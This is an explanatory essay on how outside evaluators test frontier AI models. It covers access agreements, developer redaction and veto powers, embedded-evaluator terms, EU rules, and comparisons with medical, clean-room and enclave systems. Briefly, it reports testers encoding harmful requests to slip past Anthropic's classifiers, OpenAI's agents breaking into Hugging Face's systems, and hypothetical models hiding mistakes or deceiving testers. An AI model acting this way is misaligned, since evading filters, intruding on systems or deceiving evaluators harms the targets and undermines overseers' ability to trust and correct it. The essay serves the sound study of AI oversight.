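In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to receive their major new models before and after release, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. Britain's AI Security Institute also describes its work with the two companies as voluntary in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. Each developer therefore decides whether a government may test its models.

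Developers sometimes grant a lot of access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists what the company gave the two governments' testers: early versions of its classifiers (filters that catch attempts to misuse a model), the classifiers' live scores, and internal documents on known weaknesses. The testers could also test models with no safeguards, with some, and with all of them. They found a way to encode harmful requests so that the filters missed them, and Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response. In this kind of work, testers adjust each attack after seeing how the last one failed, which they could not have done through an enclave that released only a percentage.

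The institutes keep more control over what they test and how. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* treats the choice of which risks to test as part of an evaluator's independence. But the model's owner can still influence the choice of tests through timing. The institute's lightest tests take one to two weeks, including the report, while its deepest, which involve experts and sometimes human volunteers, can take several weeks. Without refusing any tests, an owner that hands over its model ten days before release rules out the deepest ones.

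Anthropic published the details of the weaknesses the governments found, and the British institute directed readers to the company's account. A developer has good reason to fix a flaw before anyone describes it in public, but readers of its account can't tell whether it left out other findings.

Evaluators also withhold information. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises them to publish as much as they safely can, but to hold back dangerous material, attack methods and a large part of any test set. They may give a developer details of a weakness that they don't publish. The guidance also advises evaluators to disclose their relationship with the developer, so that readers know who had an interest in the result.

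### When the developer reviews the report

In its August 2025 report on GPT-5, the nonprofit evaluator METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text because OpenAI had shared sensitive information for the evaluation. Readers at least knew that OpenAI could have stopped the report.

OpenAI could also choose what to report in its own documents. In answers to a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the company named METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs among its outside testers and said it reported their findings "where possible and relevant".

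In 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR and Redwood Research, another nonprofit, investigated at OpenAI's offices. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that a planned two-day visit grew to six days over three visits. The investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

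OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. The two organisations also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but said that nothing else important to their conclusions was removed. They said that when making decisions about drafting and redaction, they considered the risk of deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents. A developer that controls future invitations can therefore influence a report without using a veto. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access involves a trade-off.

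### Tests run by a competitor

In August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published evaluations of each other's models. Evaluators usually have to ask for a favour, but here each company had something the other wanted. PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models* explains that each company ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and published its own results. Both also relaxed some of their models' safeguards that would have interfered with the testing.

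Under the arrangement, each company controlled its own methods and report, but the other company still controlled access to the models. Earlier that month, WIRED had reported that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude for breaching its terms of service, while saying that access for benchmarking and safety evaluations would continue. Anthropic could have withdrawn that access too. The two companies tested models already on sale, so the exercise doesn't show what either would let a competitor do with an unreleased one.

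### Agreeing on tasks and settings among governments

Evaluators who work together also have to agree with one another. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, has ten members, including Singapore, Kenya, the UK, the US and the European Union. Its members have run joint exercises to compare testing methods.

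The AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes the third exercise, which tested AI agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led on cybersecurity. France and Kenya contributed new tasks and tools to Singapore's part. Australia, Japan and South Korea checked its English annotations, and several countries translated the material and judged the results in their own languages.

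For cybersecurity, the institutes first agreed on a baseline of ten attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (words or parts of words) per attempt and a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choices. After running the baseline, each institute varied different settings to see what changed.

The shared settings affected the two models differently, with one solving fewer tasks as the temperature rose and the other largely unaffected. An institute that insisted on a high temperature would have made the first model look weaker, even though both took the same test. The organisers recommend finding good settings for each model before the full evaluation. The parties to a shared ruleset could agree on how to choose the settings instead of fixing one number for every model.

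The institutes used two language models to mark the answers and compared their marks with those of human annotators. One model disagreed with the humans about 23% of the time and the other about 28%, usually because the model was more lenient. A developer with a say over the choice of judge could have gained a better score without changing any of the tasks.

These exercises are of limited use for understanding joint testing that involves confidential information. The institutes mostly used public benchmarks and published the results under labels such as "Model A". Their main aim was to study methods, so nobody had much reason to block a finding.

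### What evaluators ask for

AEF-1, a standard from a group of outside evaluators called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum operating conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Evaluators can use it to record the conditions they worked under, so that readers can see whether a developer restricted the work. But the standard gives evaluators no power over a developer that rejects its conditions.

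In September 2026, evaluators set out minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers signed. Reuters reports that they asked for independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, they also argued in the letter that evaluators working inside a company shouldn't have other significant business with it.

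That last condition matters for Anthropic's choice of Accenture as its first embedded evaluator (one whose staff work inside the developer). Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work, and its chief executive told Reuters that independence and transparency are critical. But a supplier with a larger contract to protect has an obvious reason to avoid a dispute.

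### The September pledges and the terms that followed

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to accepting embedded evaluators who could publish key findings without its editorial control. Sam Altman of OpenAI soon made a similar commitment, which included "employee-like access". The argument for such access is that testing a finished model comes too late for some dangers. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development.

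Two people familiar with the private negotiations told Reuters that both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was seeking only the redaction of confidential information, not approval over the full text of reports.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may question a redaction in public as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed.

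Anthropic gives other evaluators less access than METR, which is in the highest of three tiers the company is developing. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish on similar terms. Those in the lowest tier work on narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, began in the lowest tier by reviewing one chapter of a risk report. Anthropic said it would consider expanding SecureBio's rights afterwards, so gaining editorial freedom depends partly on good relations with the company.

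On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four agreements differ considerably. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will analyse models' internals, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

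*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in some detail. Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. OpenAI approves the embedded staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report what it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Transluce isn't accepting payment, and it will use AEF-1 to document its conditions.

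Transluce controls its report, but OpenAI can request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that exist only inside OpenAI. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings. So if an internal model deceived its testers, the committee would learn about it but the public wouldn't. This is a serious gap because a main reason for embedding evaluators is to find dangers before release.

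Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, relaying a TechCrunch report, reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but not merely because it is unfavourable. Before Apollo can publish anything it learns from conversations with employees, OpenAI must formally attest to it in a signed statement. The blogger Zvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo can avoid this requirement by establishing the finding independently, and can say publicly if OpenAI declines to attest.

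| Arrangement | What the evaluator can examine | Needs approval to publish? | What the developer can still block |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's risk staff can see | No | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Yes | Any publication |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests | No | Results on internal-only models, confidential details, further access |
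| Apollo at OpenAI | Agreed claims, models and periods | No | Confidential evidence, contact with unapproved employees |

OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees it hasn't already approved.

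Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that a truly independent investigation wouldn't leave so many decisions to OpenAI. That is a reasonable objection to calling the work independent, but it doesn't make the findings worthless. Apollo and Transluce can tell readers how restrictions affected their conclusions, which many earlier evaluators couldn't do.

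Employees may also be afraid to talk, in which case a list of approved interviewees won't help much. OpenAI dismissed three employees shortly before the agreements, for what a spokesperson called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed OpenAI had dismissed them over how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed that.

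Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the board committee, or raise concerns with the committee directly. Its summary doesn't cover what happens to the findings if either side ends the pilot early. A contract could settle this by letting the evaluator publish whatever it had found by then, subject to the same redactions. Otherwise, an owner that couldn't veto a report might still prevent one by ending the work.

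### Why a developer might need a veto

Developers have good reasons to keep some findings private. A report describing a working attack on a model's safeguards would help anyone who wanted to use that attack. Anthropic also wants to protect commercially sensitive facts, such as how much computing power it uses for training. An evaluator who works at two developers could pass such facts from one to the other, even by accident. Reuters reports that the two companies discussed having employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two developers at once.

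A delay with a time limit can achieve some of this without a permanent veto. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days to fix a flaw before it publishes the details. An AI evaluator could accept a similar delay. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. A time-limited delay protects users while the developer works on a fix, without letting the developer keep postponing a finding it dislikes.

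Trade secrets are harder to handle because a secret may also be evidence of danger. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model learned to hide its mistakes because of one unusual part of its training. The owner's competitors would want to know that detail, but readers need it to judge whether the problem will return. Redacting it would leave readers with the conclusion but not the evidence for it.

The parties could let someone else see the full evidence. Transluce's unredacted report goes to a board committee that Transluce describes as independent, but the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation. A government institute, or a second evaluator under the same duty of secrecy, would be more independent of the developer and could say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion.

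### What readers can infer from silence

The main objection to a publication veto is that owners will release good results and withhold bad ones. In theory, readers can partly counter this by assuming the worst about any owner who stays silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument in 1981.

Suppose several owners have their models tested, and the models' shares of unsafe answers are spread evenly between 0% and 60%. Only the owner can release a model's score. Readers who know that every owner had a test might first assume that an owner that publishes nothing scored 30%, the average. Every owner below 30% then gains by publishing. The remaining owners average 45%, so those below 45% publish too. This continues until only the owner with the worst score has nothing to gain by publishing.

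The argument breaks down if readers don't know who had a test, as Ronald Dye showed in 1985. Suppose half of the owners never had one, and readers assume that an untested model would score 30% on average. Let $t$ be the score above which tested owners stay silent. An owner with exactly that score should be indifferent between publishing it and staying silent, so $t$ must equal the average that readers expect from a silent owner:

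$$t = \frac{\tfrac12 \cdot 30 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{60-t}{60} \cdot \tfrac{60+t}{2}}{\tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac{60-t}{60}}$$

The solution is a cutoff of about 35% unsafe answers. Owners whose models score worse than that, such as one with 38%, stay silent and so look the same as owners who had no test. About 41% of the tested owners do this.

The right to announce that a test took place is valuable even if the evaluator can't publish the score. The right to announce that the owner removed something is also valuable. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as an essential part of the agreement.

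Real readers don't reason this carefully, and some redactions are harmless. If every report contains a few, readers can't treat each one as an admission. Evaluators could help by stating whether a redaction affected a conclusion, as Transluce intends to do.

### What Meta could block in its 2020 election study

A developer can give up its veto over publication and still shape what outsiders find. In the best-documented example, which comes from social media, Facebook (now Meta) agreed in 2020 to study its platforms' effects on the US election with outside academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker.

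Under the agreement, the academics had the final say over the analysis and wording of the papers, and Meta had no right to approve a paper before publication. Meta could reject a proposed study only on legal, privacy or practical grounds. It paid for the data collection, but the academics took no payment from it. The teams registered their plans in advance, which made it harder for anyone to drop an inconvenient result.

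But the academics couldn't work with the raw data. Meta's employees ran the analyses that needed it, and the academics relied on them to explain what the company recorded and how its systems worked. Meta could also influence which studies advanced first, because its staff did much of the work.

The first four papers appeared in *Science* and *Nature* in July 2023. In one experiment, researchers replaced some users' algorithmic Facebook feeds with chronological ones for three months. This changed what those users saw but had no detectable effect on political polarisation. Meta's president of global affairs, Nick Clegg, presented the results as further evidence that its platforms' main features don't cause harmful polarisation on their own.

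The project had also appointed an observer, Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Independence by permission* (2023), published alongside the papers in *Science*, he judged the research rigorous and trustworthy but argued that the project shouldn't be a model for future collaborations. Meta had set much of the agenda, and how it framed workflow choices had affected which studies came out first. Wagner also pointed out that outside researchers don't know what information they are missing about a company's systems, and the company has no clear incentive to tell them.

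The academics could answer strongly any suspicion that Meta had altered their findings, because they controlled the text and had registered their plans. Wagner agreed that the work was sound, but he objected that there were questions nobody got to ask, which a right to publish can't protect. But outsiders couldn't have run these experiments without Meta's permission, so the choice in 2020 was between this arrangement and no experiment.

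A later dispute supported Wagner's point about hidden details. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues argued in a letter in *Science* that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm during the election period that reduced the amount of untrustworthy news in people's feeds. The users who kept the ordinary feed therefore weren't seeing what Facebook normally showed. The study's researchers defended their results, which they had already cautioned against applying too broadly. Even so, Meta had been able to change the system while outsiders were testing it. In an enclave, the fingerprint of a weights file prevents this problem, but an embedded evaluator who studies a company's live systems has no such protection.

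### Laws that limit a refusal

European law has begun to require companies to give researchers some of the access they could previously refuse. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act lets researchers request internal data from very large online platforms to study risks to society. A researcher applies to a national regulator, which vets the application and sends the platform a formal request.

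The platform can't refuse the request outright, but it has 15 days to ask the regulator to amend it. It can do so on only two grounds: it doesn't have the data, or access would create significant security problems or expose confidential information, such as trade secrets. It must also propose another way to provide access. The platform can therefore raise the same concerns that Anthropic and OpenAI have about outside evaluators, but the regulator judges them and has 15 days to decide.

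In December 2025 the European Commission enforced a related part of the law when it fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers access to public data.

The EU's AI Act goes further for AI models, but it gives the power to the Commission, not researchers. Under Article 92, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether its provider follows the law, if the documents it has obtained aren't enough. It can also investigate risks that could affect the whole EU. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, but must give reasons and a deadline. It can appoint independent experts to do the testing. A provider that doesn't comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

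Article 92 of the EU AI Act removes most of the model owner's bargaining power, since the owner can no longer avoid a test by declining to sign an agreement. The Commission must still protect trade secrets it obtains. But the Act doesn't keep the test prompts secret from the owner, who receives them if the Commission's experts use the owner's ordinary API.

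## Joint approval in medical benchmarking, data clean rooms and research environments

Hospitals, advertisers and statistics offices already let outsiders compute on data that they won't hand over. Some of their systems involve far more organisations than the double-blind trials did, so they provide evidence of how joint approval works when it is routine. But these systems mostly protect patient records and customer lists, which are easier to protect than model weights in some ways and harder in others.

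### Who approves what in MedPerf

A model that finds tumours on one hospital's scans may fail on another's, so its developer needs to test it at many hospitals. But hospitals can't easily release their scans. MedPerf, an open-source platform from MLCommons (the consortium behind the AILuminate prompts), sends the model to each hospital, which runs it locally and returns only the scores.

Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, describe several separate approvals:

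| Who | What they approve |
|---|---|
| Platform administrator | Whether a new benchmark may appear on the platform |
| Benchmark committee | Which models and datasets may take part |
| Data owner, such as a hospital | Each model before it runs, and the results before they leave |
| Model owner | Sharing its model's results more widely, if the committee allows this |

The committee, which may include regulators, doctors, patients' representatives and the owners, in effect writes the shared rules. It defines the medical task and supplies the code that prepares the data and scores the answers.

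A hospital approves the results after it has seen them, so it could hold back a score it dislikes, like a developer with a veto over publication. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that one model reached 95% accuracy at one institution and 63% at another. If the second had withheld its result, readers would have seen 95% instead of an average of 79%. Hospitals have less reason than developers to hide a bad score, since the model isn't theirs, but a hospital might not want to publish evidence that its own scans are badly labelled. MedPerf's server records which steps each participant has run, so a committee could at least count the results that were never submitted.

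### What MedPerf has shown at scale

In FeTS, a brain tumour competition, researchers used MedPerf to test 41 models at 32 sites on six continents. By August 2024, according to MLCommons, 51 institutions had registered datasets for a follow-up study. The published double-blind trials of language models each involved only a few organisations.

Running all 41 models at all 32 sites would have meant 1,312 runs. At 28 minutes each, the time one approval took in the 2024 trial with Anthropic, the approval meetings would have lasted about 612 hours. MedPerf saves time by standardising everything it can. Every model comes in the same kind of software container and has a single function that takes prepared data and returns predictions. The scoring code is also the same for everyone, so a hospital has much less new code to review for each model.

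MLCommons says that researchers can evaluate several models through the same hospitals in hours instead of months, but gives no timings. The participants' feedback was largely positive, but Karargyris and colleagues report complaints that the documentation was thin and that the software logged few details of errors. The software also gave administrators so little information about the datasets that they had to inspect each pairing of model and dataset by hand before approving it.

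Legal negotiations may take longer than any of this. Hospitals usually need an agreement before they share data, and reaching one often takes several months or more. Karargyris and colleagues hope standard terms can replace much of this negotiation, because the software already sets most of the safeguards. The same approach could help AI evaluators, who otherwise have to negotiate separately with each developer.

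Standard questions also limit what anyone can learn. *Multi-center Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (2026), which compares several medical research platforms, points out that MedPerf doesn't let researchers explore the data, since the sites must run the benchmarks. Standard questions work for testing whether a model can outline a tumour, but less well for finding dangerous abilities, because testers often choose their next question after reading the last answer.

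The original version of MedPerf protects the hospital much better than the model's owner. The model runs on the hospital's computers, so the owner relies on a contract to stop the hospital from copying it. Karargyris and colleagues left protection of the model to later versions. An owner might accept this for a small tumour model, but the owner of a commercial model is unlikely to send a 140-gigabyte weights file to 32 hospitals. MedPerf can also test a model through its owner's API, but then the owner's servers process the patient data.

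### Moving medical tests into an enclave

MLCommons tried automating a data owner's approval in a proof of concept with Intel and the University of Notre Dame. In the ordinary workflow, hospital staff have to run every test themselves. In the proof of concept, a hospital put its dataset in an enclave with a software contract that stated how others could use the data. When someone requested a test, the contract and the enclave checked each other's attestations, and the enclave ran only what the contract allowed. MLCommons says the proof of concept validated the approach but doesn't report how many tests it ran or how much staff time the approach saved.

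In August 2026, Google Cloud and MLCommons made MedPerf available in Confidential Space, the Google system that hosted AVERI's test of Gemini. The FeTS researchers already use the machines, which combine Intel processors with NVIDIA H100s. Mitchell relays the claim that neither the participants nor Google can see the patient data or the model's code during a test. The report doesn't include running times or the number of hospitals that have used the enclave. The accuracy figures of 95% and 63% show why testing at several hospitals matters, but they aren't evidence about the enclave's security.

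Google Cloud's Confidential Space separates the people who write the code from those who run the machine and those who own the data. According to the *Confidential Space security overview*, each data owner sets the permissions on its own data and can't change the code alone. The operator can manage the machine but can't read the data or the results. Each owner can therefore veto the use of its own data, provided that it checks the code before granting permission.

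NCC Group reviewed the in-scope components of Confidential Space and found no vulnerabilities in the time allotted. This review is better evidence than Google's own description, although the consultants would not have seen code that a customer later runs in the enclave. A hospital testing a university's model may accept having Google's services also verify the attestation, as they did for Trask and colleagues, because Google has no stake in the score.

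### How members vote in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) gives organisations a more general way to approve changes together. It is open-source software for running a shared service inside enclaves on several machines. The organisations that govern the service are called members, and the machines' operators need not be among them. *Confidential Consortium Framework* (Howard, Alder and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of banks that run a shared payments system without fully trusting one another or the cloud company.

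The members' rules are in a script called the constitution, which lists the changes that members can propose and calculates from their votes whether a proposal passes. The default constitution accepts a proposal once more than half of the members have voted for it.

Microsoft's *Proposing and Voting for a Proposal* goes through an example in which three members decide whether to admit a fourth:

1. The first member signs and submits a proposal to add the newcomer. The proposal is now open and has no votes, because proposing something doesn't count as voting for it.
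2. The first member votes yes. That makes one vote out of three, so the proposal stays open.
3. The second member votes no, and the proposal still stays open.
4. The third member votes yes. Two of the three members are now in favour, so the software adds the newcomer immediately.

Members use the same process to replace the service's code, approve new enclave software or rewrite the constitution. Under the default rules, approving new enclave software cancels every other open proposal, so members have to reconsider those proposals with the new software in mind.

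Each vote is a small program that returns yes or no. It can read the proposal and the service's current state, and CCF reruns all the votes whenever a new one arrives. An owner could therefore vote yes on condition that the service has recorded fewer than 12 runs, and that vote would become a no if the twelfth run happened before the other owners had voted.

Conditional votes need to be written carefully. One of Microsoft's sample votes approves a proposal to renew a machine's certificate for up to a year, but it checks only the first action in the proposal. If a second action replaced the constitution, the vote would approve the replacement too. Microsoft also supplies a much safer template, which first checks that the proposal contains exactly one action. Each vote applies to a single proposal, so the member can still read all of it before voting.

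Each member can vote only once on a proposal. If the owner's reviewer votes yes and then notices a harmful line while waiting for the others to vote, the owner can't change its vote. It has to persuade the proposer to withdraw the proposal or another member to vote no.

CCF records proposals and votes unencrypted, with signatures, so that anyone with a copy of the record can audit them. A proposal for a joint evaluation therefore mustn't contain secret prompts or inference code, though it could contain fingerprints of them. Members can also see how others have voted, which could influence undecided reviewers.

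### Writing a veto for each asset owner

Microsoft provides a sample constitution that gives every member a veto. A single vote against a proposal rejects it, and otherwise the proposal passes once a majority has voted. With two members, a majority is both of them, so this works as a mutual veto. With three, the first two can pass a proposal before the third has voted, which leaves the third too late to veto it.

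A mutual veto needs a rule that waits for each owner:

```
owners = every member whose assets the proposal affects
if any owner has voted no:       reject
if every owner has voted yes:    accept
otherwise:                       leave open
```

The difference shows up when somebody doesn't vote. Suppose that a proposal affects the assets of all three members:

| Votes in order | Default majority | Microsoft's sample veto | Every owner must approve |
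|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, no, yes | Accepted | Rejected | Rejected |
| Yes, yes, then silence | Accepted | Accepted | Open |
| Yes, then silence from two | Open | Open | Open |

The short rule above fails if the script finds no affected owners. "Every owner has voted yes" is then logically true because the list is empty. CCF runs the constitution as soon as a member submits a proposal, so the proposal would pass before anyone had voted. To prevent this, the script should treat any proposal it can't classify as affecting everyone.

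Some proposals affect every owner even if they don't mention an asset:

| Proposed change | How it could defeat an owner's veto |
|---|---|
| Replace the service's code | The new code could send the asset to someone else |
| Allow new enclave software | The same, in a layer beneath the service's code |
| Add or remove a member | The owner could lose its vote |
| Rewrite the constitution | The new version could leave out the veto |
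| Lower the recovery threshold | A smaller group could decrypt the stored data |

The recovery threshold matters when most of the machines have failed. CCF encrypts the service's private data and splits the recovery key into shares, one for each participating member. Any $k$ of the $n$ shares can reconstruct the key, while fewer than $k$ reveal nothing. If five members set $k$ at three, any three with a copy of the stored data could presumably pool their shares and decrypt it without the other two's consent. Setting $k$ at five prevents that, but then nobody can recover the data if one member loses its share. An AI evaluation could avoid this trade-off by using CCF only to record approvals and keeping the weights and prompts out of its storage, since each side still has its own copy of its asset.

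### When a member stops voting

Microsoft's account of the process mentions no deadline, so if the evaluator closes down or loses its signing key and never votes again, any proposal that needs its approval stays open indefinitely. If removing the evaluator also needs its vote, the other members can't remove it.

Members vote on changes to the service's code and rules, but ordinary users can call functions in the approved code without a vote. If those functions include running a test, members can't stop further tests under the existing rules by not voting. An owner who wants to approve each test has to make each one a new proposal or write the approval step into the code.

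A deadline could solve this, but CCF counts votes only when a new one arrives, so someone would have to prompt it after the deadline. The time would also have to come from a clock that the machine's operator can't change. Passing the deadline must also have a harmless result. For example, the members could agree at the start that the others may remove a member after 60 days of silence, but only if the service erases that member's assets at the same moment.

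Another of Microsoft's sample constitutions lets operators replace machines during routine maintenance without a majority vote. This is fairly safe because a new machine can join only if it runs software that the members have already approved.

Howard and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, used formal methods to check the part of CCF that keeps the machines' records consistent. They also report that Microsoft uses CCF in its commercial services. These are reasonable evidence that the software counts and records votes reliably, but they don't show that members read proposals carefully or settle disputes well. The paper focuses on enclaves in Intel's ordinary processors, but a large language model also needs graphics processors. CCF could still record the votes while a separate enclave ran the model.

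### Rules in commercial clean rooms

Azure Confidential Clean Rooms, a Microsoft service, makes this division. A data clean room lets companies analyse their combined data without giving each other copies. A retailer and a television channel might use one to count how many people bought a product after seeing its advertisement. Microsoft's *Confidential Clean Rooms* describes a governance component, built on CCF, that checks for approval from the relevant collaborators before a query runs. The component also checks that each collaborator has consented to the use of its sensitive data. Separate enclaves do the analysis.

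The definition of "relevant" matters here, as that of "touches" did in the general rule for a mutual veto. A company joining a clean room should find out whether its approval is needed for every query that uses its data or only for the first. Microsoft adds that participants can withhold their decryption keys until attestation succeeds. These descriptions come from Microsoft itself, which offers analysis between several parties as a preview that customers have to sign up for.

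Amazon's AWS Clean Rooms relies more on rules that each data owner attaches to its own table in advance. A query that combines several tables must satisfy all their rules. One type of rule allows only totals and averages, and leaves out any group with fewer people than the owner's minimum. Another allows lists of individual records that two tables share. A third lets the owner review the text of a query and approve that query alone, which is the closest of the three to approving a computation request.

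The owners therefore don't need to meet and vote on each query. Minimum group sizes make sense for a table with one row per customer, but they don't transfer well to a language model. A group of weights isn't safe to release just because it is large. The third kind of rule, in which the owner approves a fixed piece of code, is the useful one for a model.

### The Federal Trade Commission's warning

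In November 2024, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, warned that data clean rooms don't protect privacy by default. The protection depends on the limits companies set, which can be very weak. The staff also warned that sharing data through a clean room doesn't excuse a company from obeying the law or keeping its promises to customers. These warnings were staff guidance, not a finding against a particular product.

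Under AWS's rules, two companies could use the same clean room service to produce either a total for thousands of people or a list of individual customers, and both could truthfully say that they had used a clean room. Similarly, readers learn very little from being told that an AI evaluation ran in an enclave unless they also know what information the ruleset allowed out.

The warning also concerns people who have no vote, since two companies can both approve a query that harms their customers. MedPerf partly addresses this by allowing patients' representatives to sit on the benchmark committee. Organisations running AI evaluations could do something similar if the prompts included real people's conversations or medical records.

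### Checking results before they leave

Researchers who need sensitive public records, such as tax or health data, often work in a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they can analyse the data but can't take anything out themselves. When a researcher wants to publish a table, trained staff first check whether it could identify anyone.

Suppose a table shows one person with a rare disease in a small town. The neighbours could probably work out who it is, so the checker would ask the researcher to merge the town with others or remove the figure. Many services have a second person repeat the check. Checkers also have to consider tables that the researcher has already taken out of the research environment, because the difference between two totals that are harmless on their own can expose one person.

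Semi-automated tools do the routine checks. SACRO, a British project, built software that tests a table against the service's rules as the researcher creates it. It can flag groups that are too small, or totals that come mostly from one company. Researchers can then fix problems before they submit anything. A human checker still makes the final decision and can allow a justified exception.

A service can easily time its checks, but counting their mistakes is much harder. Saltzer and Schroeder observed that, with access rules, people complain about a wrong refusal but may never notice a wrong release. A low number of known leaks is therefore weak evidence that the checks work.

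Output checking would make up for a weakness in approving code beforehand, since the checker sees what the code produced. It works best on tables, for which statisticians have developed clear tests. No equivalent test exists for 380 unsafe answers in prose, where a trade secret might take up half a sentence.

Choosing a checker is also harder in a joint evaluation. A research service's staff can look at a table because they already work for the organisation that holds the data. A model's answers can expose either side's secrets, so the checker might have to come from a third organisation. Research services also tell checkers to judge only whether a result would reveal someone's data, not the quality of the research. An evaluation would need the same restriction, or a checker could block a score because it was embarrassing.

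### Mock data first, then an enclave

ManaTEE, which TikTok started in 2024, combines a research environment with an enclave. A researcher first writes and tests code on mock data, then submits it to run on the real data inside the enclave. The project is now open source under the Linux Foundation's Confidential Computing Consortium.

Sun and Choi, who both work for TikTok, explain in *ManaTEE* how to use the system to test AI models. The model's owner uploads it and agrees on an evaluation script with an outside party. The enclave runs the script and signs the results, together with fingerprints of the model and the script, so the outside party can check that the score came from that model and script. Sun and Choi don't report a trial between two organisations or measure the system's speed.

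The paper claims that even a malicious script couldn't extract the model, but it doesn't describe an egress limit. Without one, the script could hide pieces of the weights in the results.

The signed report may also not prove that it comes from the current run. Sun and Choi say that it includes a nonce (a number used once), but also that the nonce field holds a fingerprint of the model, which is the same in every run. An evaluator should insist on adding its own random number.

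Sun and Choi's example uses a popular library of public benchmarks, so only the model's owner needs protection. An evaluator with private prompts would also need control over who could decrypt them.

They want outsiders to be confident that the owner hasn't picked the best of several results. A signature can't provide that confidence, because the best of ten scores would also have a valid signature. Every run would also have to require the evaluator's approval.
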